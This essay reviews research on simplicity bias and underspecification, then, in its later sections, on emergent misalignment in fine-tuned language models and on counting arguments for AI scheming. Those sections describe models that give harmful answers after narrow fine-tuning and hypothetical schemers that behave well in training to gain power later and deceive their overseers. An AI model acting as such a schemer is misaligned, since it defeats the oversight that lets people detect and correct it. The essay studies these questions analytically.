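When two features each predict the label, a preference for simplicity can make a network ignore one of them completely. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by joining MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. Every image in one class had a 0 above a car, and every image in the other had a 1 above a truck, so either the digit or the photograph was enough to identify the class.

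Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy on images that each contained a photograph and a digit. Shuffling the photographs among the test images hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits left the outputs unrelated to the true class. The photographs were learnable, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

The team also built artificial datasets in which they measured a feature's simplicity exactly, by the number of thresholds a classifier needs to separate the two classes. A simple feature needs one, while a complex feature needs several because the classes alternate in bands. When trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the class perfectly, fully connected networks used only the simple one.

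The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In one dataset, it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features, with seven bands, could give 100%. The networks got about 95% of test examples right. Without the simple feature, networks of the same sizes learned the complex ones and reached 100%. So a preference for simplicity can lower accuracy even on new examples from the training distribution.

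These results also limit what the maximum-margin theorem can explain. A boundary that used all the features would have a much larger margin, but gradient descent did not find it. Shah and colleagues proved this for a network with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset. Their experiments don't show whether the preference comes from the prior or from training.

They also tried two common remedies. Combining several networks did not help, because all of them ignored the same features. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, did not help either. They did not try the learned activation functions that Teney and colleagues later used to reduce the simplicity bias.

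In photographs, it is much harder to say what counts as one feature, or which of two features is simpler. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and propose a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples are more complex for the model than others.

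### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The networks in the digit experiment all failed in the same way, but networks can fail in different ways after the same training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source.

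Researchers trained models repeatedly, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting models performed practically the same on ordinary tests, but their results varied on stress tests, which check particular kinds of behaviour, for example by adding noise to images or measuring performance separately for different groups of people. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

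D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous. A classifier trained on photographs of such lesions does better on similar photographs if it uses the ink, so every model that scores well is likely to learn the same shortcut. With underspecification, a model that behaves well on the stress tests may score just as highly as the others, but nothing in the training procedure selects it.

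In the digit experiment, nearly all the probability in the posterior over functions is on functions that use the same shortcut, whereas in underspecification it is spread over functions that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Training several networks and comparing their answers can reveal underspecification but not a shared shortcut.

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*. They studied models that adjust some of their weights during use, without labels, to make their predictions more confident. On blurred ImageNet photographs, five runs ended with almost equal confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. This result is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the runs matched in confidence rather than in accuracy on held-out examples.

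Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards to train agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still moved skilfully but often ran past it to the end of the level.

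They also found that agents missed the coin less often when even a small share of the training levels had it in a random place. Those levels give the agent evidence against the rule "run right", as a few strings beginning with 1 would in the 7-bit problem. The experiment did not measure which of the two rules was simpler for the network, although the result is often taken as an example of simplicity bias.

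### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Despite these failures, ordinary test accuracy is often a good guide to which of two models will do better on unfamiliar inputs. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models on ordinary test data and on data from a changed source, such as newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, or wildlife photographs from new locations. Accuracy usually fell, but the models with the best ordinary accuracy also tended to do best on the changed data. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the results lay close to a straight line across different architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training.

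The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue images from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues later reported real datasets where models with better ordinary accuracy can do worse after the distribution changes. The Bayesian averages studied by Izmailov and colleagues also broke the pattern. They beat standard training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but did much worse on heavily pixelated ones.

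The straight line is compatible with underspecification because it describes models whose ordinary accuracy varies widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy. The line doesn't hold for every kind of change. In the digit experiment, networks with perfect ordinary accuracy did no better than chance once the digits were shuffled.

### Why more data can help and then harm

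The amount of training data can also determine which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest message that describes both a model and the training labels. For N examples, it chooses the model p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the length of the model's description in bits. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label with this model instead of the true probabilities. The first term stays the same as the training set grows, while the second grows in proportion to N. A more complex model therefore reduces the total number of bits only if there is enough data.

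Suppose there are three possible models for separating photographs of water birds from photographs of land birds. The first relies on whether there is water in the background. The second relies on the shape of the bird. The third uses shape too, but also uses small details to infer where the photograph was taken, and takes account of which birds are common there. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Length (bits) | Excess cost per example (bits) | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
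|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.30 | **400** | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1,100 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Shape and place | 5,000 | 0.02 | 5,020 | 5,200 | **7,000** |

The shape model is 900 bits longer than the background model but saves 0.20 bits per example, so it becomes the better choice after 900/0.20 = 4,500 examples. The third model is 4,000 bits longer than the shape model and saves 0.08 bits more per example, so it becomes the best of the three after 4,000/0.08 = 50,000 examples.

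In a new place, the background may be misleading, and so may the details that the third model relies on, but the bird's shape is still a reliable cue. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples therefore makes the learner more robust, but increasing it to 100,000 makes it less robust, even though its accuracy on photographs from the old places keeps rising. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect against this.

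The range of dataset sizes where the learner chooses the robust model can also disappear. If the third model were only 1,300 bits long, its total description length would fall below the background model's at about 4,300 examples, before the shape model's ever became the shortest. No amount of data from the same places would then lead the learner to choose the shape model. Photographs from more varied places might, because they would make the background a worse predictor and so increase the extra bits the background model needs per example.

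### Tests with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training small fully connected networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first experiment, colour was a shortcut. Digits of 5 and above were red and the rest green in three quarters of the images, and the colours were reversed in the other quarter. A model that uses only colour is right 75% of the time, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.81 bits each, while a model that reads the shape perfectly requires no extra bits. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more, as the theory predicts.

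In the second experiment, the team reversed the colours for half of the images, so colour alone was useless. They also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a model that used only shape to 85% accuracy. Each image had a pattern of pixels along one edge, chosen from 50 patterns for one colour scheme or 50 for the other. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the colour scheme and then use the colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. As the training set grew, the networks' reliance on shape rose and then fell as they learned to use the patterns. This method would fail on images with unfamiliar patterns.

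The team repeated the experiments with different amounts of noise and between 1 and 100 patterns for each colour scheme. The training set sizes at which the networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, however, while the theory predicts sudden switches. Marty and colleagues think this is because a real network can use both features at once, while their theory covers only models that use one or the other.

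The predictions depend on how the team measured L(p). They trained networks on data where only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the networks had learned it. For instance, if a network's loss is 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples and 0.2 bits after that, the model's length, L(p), is 100 × 0.8 = 80 bits. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples.

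This makes the high correlation less surprising. The theory predicts how features will compete from how quickly the same kind of network learns each one separately, not from an independent measure of simplicity. The prediction is still useful, because it could have failed if features interacted strongly during training. But the measured length reflects both the prior and the effects of gradient descent, so the experiments cannot separate the two.

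Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining a network on a large, varied dataset shortens the description of a robust model, because the network already contains part of it. If pretraining cut the length of the shape model from 1,000 bits to 400, the learner would switch to it at 1,500 examples instead of 4,500. But pretraining could also shorten the third model. If that model's length fell from 5,000 bits to 2,000 as well, the learner would abandon the shape model at 20,000 examples instead of 50,000.

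## Fine-tuned language models and arguments about what AI systems will learn

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, but the language models people use go through several stages of training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They or their customers may then fine-tune it for a particular purpose by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples.

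### The prior that pretraining leaves behind

Fine-tuning starts from weights that earlier training has shaped, so P(f), which describes a network with random weights, is no longer the relevant prior. One replacement uses small random changes to the existing weights. If θ₀ stands for those weights and δ for a random change, then

P₀(f) = the probability that a network with weights θ₀ + δ computes f.

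P₀ can favour functions that a random network would almost never compute. A random network has practically no chance of outputting a scene from *Hamlet*, but a model pretrained on the play might output one after a slight change to its weights.

Some earlier results still apply to fine-tuned models because they hold for any weights or any prior. A ReLU network's output continues in straight lines far from the origin whatever its weights are. The PAC-Bayes bound allows any prior that does not depend on the fine-tuning examples, including one centred on the pretrained weights. Suppose a network drawn from a random prior fits 1,000 yes-or-no fine-tuning examples with probability 2^(−1000), while one drawn from a prior close to the pretrained weights fits them with probability 2^(−50). Ignoring the small terms for failure probability, switching from the first prior to the second raises the guaranteed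 accuracy from 50% to about 97%. The guarantee still covers only fresh examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

The bias of random networks towards simple functions does not carry over easily to fine-tuned language models, because pretraining moves the weights far from a typical random draw. SGD may also not match the posterior as closely in these models, since Mingard and colleagues found the close match in small networks on easy tasks. Guess and check cannot test this, because the chance of drawing even a small language model at random is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that chance, and they think the strongest version of the claim, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks.

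Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can also generalise differently. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) cites a study that repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the same data. Some of the resulting models generalised almost identically on new tasks, while others behaved completely differently.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an example they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on conversations in which the assistant supplies code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's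 GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the broader change, so extra training on code was not enough to produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material did not cause it either, so the change depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the code as well as on the code itself.

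At least two rules fit the main training set. One is to write insecure code, and another is to give harmful answers of every kind. They differ only on prompts unlike the training prompts, such as "I am bored", so testing the model on more coding requests would not show which rule it had learned.

Other teams have since produced the effect with different data, including risky financial advice and bad advice on car maintenance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) added two datasets of human-written answers to the same chemistry questions from an online forum. One contained the most upvoted answers and the other the most downvoted. Both datasets led to some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers led to more.

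Even well-rated answers had some effect of this kind, which suggests that part of the change comes from forgetting earlier safety training. Exact Bayesian conditioning would not allow this, because a learner that conditioned on the safety examples and then on the new ones would still have to fit the safety examples. Fine-tuning does not require this, since the loss includes only the new data and the weights only tend to stay near their starting point. P₀ is therefore a better model of fine-tuning than a second round of conditioning that keeps all the earlier evidence.

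A small change to the weights is enough to produce the effect. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with rank-1 adapters in nine layers of a model with 14 billion weights. An adapter keeps the existing weights fixed and adds the product of two small matrices to a layer's weight matrix. A rank-1 adapter for a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself. Such a small addition can hardly contain everything a model needs to give harmful answers on many subjects, so most of that ability must already have been in the model.

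If earlier training acts as a prior, the model before fine-tuning should help predict which questions will get harmful answers afterwards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested this on 1,414 everyday questions and 320 from a benchmark of harmful behaviour. A linear regression on the model's internal signals for each question, recorded before fine-tuning, explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmless the later answers were. Scores from the pretrained model, without instruction or safety training, also correlated with the later scores, but only at about 0.3 on average. Fine-tuning one model on different narrow datasets gave different patterns of harmful answers, so the prior cannot fully explain them.

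### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad advice about finance and still answer other questions normally. In a further 2026 study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared this narrow solution with general misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues summarise the result as showing that general misalignment is much easier to achieve, in terms of both efficiency (the size of the weight change a solution needs) and stability (how well it survives random disturbances to the weights).

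A linear model with two weights illustrates what these measures can show. Suppose every question has a common feature of strength 1, and financial questions also have a second feature of strength 0.5. Fine-tuning changes the weight on the common feature by a and the weight on the financial feature by b. The harmfulness of an answer then rises by a + 0.5b on financial questions and by a on all others. The training data contain only financial questions, and the model fits them when a + 0.5b = 1.

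| Solution | a | b | Size of weight change | Rise on financial questions | Rise on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully general | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fully narrow | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from no change | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |

The narrow solution needs a weight change twice as large as the general one does, because it uses only the weaker feature. Gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits the training data, and that change carries most of the harmfulness over to other questions. Adding training examples with normal answers to other questions would force *a* to zero and make the model learn the narrow solution.

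Random sampling gives the same result on average. If we draw a and b independently from a standard Gaussian and keep only the draws that fit, a has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. So a preference for small weight changes is compatible with explanations based on either volume or gradient descent. The volume explanation depends on the distribution of changes. If that distribution were uniform over a wide range, all solutions that fit would be equally likely, but gradient descent would still end at a = 0.8.

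Stability is more directly related to volume, since a solution that withstands larger disturbances has a larger region around it. But like the volumes measured around single trained networks, stability is a local measure, and it could miss many other small regions that correspond to the narrow solution. Even a clear difference in volume would not show that volume determines what gradient descent finds. A more direct test would be to sample adapters that fit the data, without training them, and see how often they are generally misaligned.

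Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues instead varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better general behaviour than the other. The differences they found were small and shrank as they sampled more answers, as chance differences would. The general solution therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular schedule. This doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because every run used gradient descent from the same starting model.

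They also found evidence for how the change spreads. In the linear model, each step moves the weights in the direction of the training input, so training affects another question more when its features overlap more with those of the training questions. In the real models, fine-tuning shifted the internal signals for training prompts and unrelated prompts in similar directions. The shifts measured at the end of the prompt tended to be more alike for prompts whose signals had overlapped more before fine-tuning.

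### The counting argument for scheming

Researchers can detect emergent misalignment by asking a model the right questions. Some researchers worry about a model that would hide its goals from such tests. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed AI would be a schemer if it were trained with standard methods, understood its own situation, and were somewhat better than human level.

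Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment and thinks gradient descent will favour it by default. He considers both the case where the final model depends heavily on the path training takes and the case where similar runs all end at roughly the same simple solution. He leans slightly towards the second, partly because of Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with the posterior.

His argument for the second case assumes training so thorough that any model that does well must fully understand what the developers want. He treats a model as having world knowledge, a planning procedure, and a goal. An aligned model and a schemer need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in the goal. The aligned model's weights must specify the intended goal or something that reliably points to it. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because planning for that goal will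 lead it to behave well for now. So there are far more possible schemers, and the simplest may need much less information in its weights.

Schemers also have a disadvantage, because they must do extra reasoning to get from their goal to good behaviour. A preference for fast computation would count against them, but Hubinger expects developers to avoid a strong preference for speed because he thinks it makes models generalise worse.

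Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. The strict version goes directly from "more schemers than non-schemers perform well" to "SGD will probably select a schemer". He doubts this step because it treats all the models as equally likely, even though SGD may be more likely to produce one type. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, 100 extra steps of gradient descent would overcome the difference if each step could halve the remaining possibilities, and a large training run may have over a million steps.

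He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which a model could become a schemer in many ways and still do well in training, so people should take scheming seriously unless they have a strong reason to rule it out. He admits that this argument is informal.

Carlsmith also doubts that simpler goals give schemers much of an advantage. Schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of things like honesty and human values, so a schemer's simpler goal reduces only the information needed to select one concept as the goal. Selecting one of a million concepts, for example, takes only about 20 bits.

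### Counting functions or parameters

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They give the example of a network trained to add four-digit numbers, with 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. After 992 training examples, about 10^430,096,561 functions still fit, and almost all of them are wrong on most new pairs. Real networks learn to generalise, although the counting argument implies that training will find one of these inaccurate functions.

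Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how someone divides the possibilities. Counting individual goals makes schemers look likely, while counting "schemer" and "non-schemer" as two possibilities gives each a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

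A more specific diagnosis, based on the parameter-to-function map, appeared in a draft of their essay but not in the published version. The addition argument counts functions, but training searches through parameter settings, and simple functions each correspond to far more settings than complex ones do. Hubinger agreed that counting functions would not work, and replied that his own argument had always been about parameter settings.

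This reply avoids the objection but makes the argument much harder to complete. It requires comparing the total prior probability of all schemers that fit the training data with that of all non-schemers that fit. Each total is the number of functions multiplied by their average probability. Suppose there are 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer. If schemers are on average 2^120 times less probable, the non-schemers' total is larger by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. If they are only 2^80 times less probable, the schemers' total is larger by the same factor. Hubinger has said that researchers do not understand neural networks' parameter spaces well enough to do this count effectively.

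A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives a reason why the count might favour schemers. If every long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour in training, the part of the model that specifies the goal can specify any of them. This freedom increases the volume of parameter space that schemers occupy, as unneeded weights increase the volume in Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem about narrow teachers. On this view, counting possible goals and looking for the simplest specification are two ways of making the same argument.

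But the extra volume exists only if the model stores its goal separately, so that the goal can change without affecting anything else. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely because networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour rather than as separate components. A schemer also needs weights that let it plan and deceive, which reduces the available volume. The commenter accepts this but argues that any very powerful AI would have these abilities anyway.

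Belrose and Pope also cite neural networks' bias toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer would go against this bias, because it would have to switch abruptly from good behaviour to bad in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This argument is reasonable for a network with random weights but weaker for a language model. Pretraining has already taught the model to respond to small differences in text, such as the addition of the word "not", so learning to respond to another may require only a small change to its weights.

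### What measurements of volume could decide

Evidence about the parameter-to-function map is enough to reject any argument that gives every function the same probability, but it does not show what share of the remaining volume belongs to schemers. The experiments Hubinger cites cannot show this either, because Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its outputs on 100 images from the same source as the training data. By a similar test, an honest model and a schemer that behaves well throughout training would count as the same function. SGD could therefore match the posterior perfectly on such a test and still produce schemers more or less often than sampling from the posterior would.

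Training on more varied levels helped the CoinRun agents because the competing rules led to different behaviour on those levels. A schemer would also do well on such levels, so the CoinRun result is little evidence about scheming.

Researchers could deliberately train a model to scheme and compare the volume around it with the volume around an ordinary model that performs equally well. They would need to measure both under a prior that reflects pretraining, since a schemer that takes up very little of the space of random weights might be only a small change away from a pretrained model. The extra training goal might itself reduce the schemer's volume, as it may have done for the poisoned networks. The comparison would also cover only the regions around two models, whereas the counting argument concerns the total volume of all schemers and all non-schemers that fit the training data.
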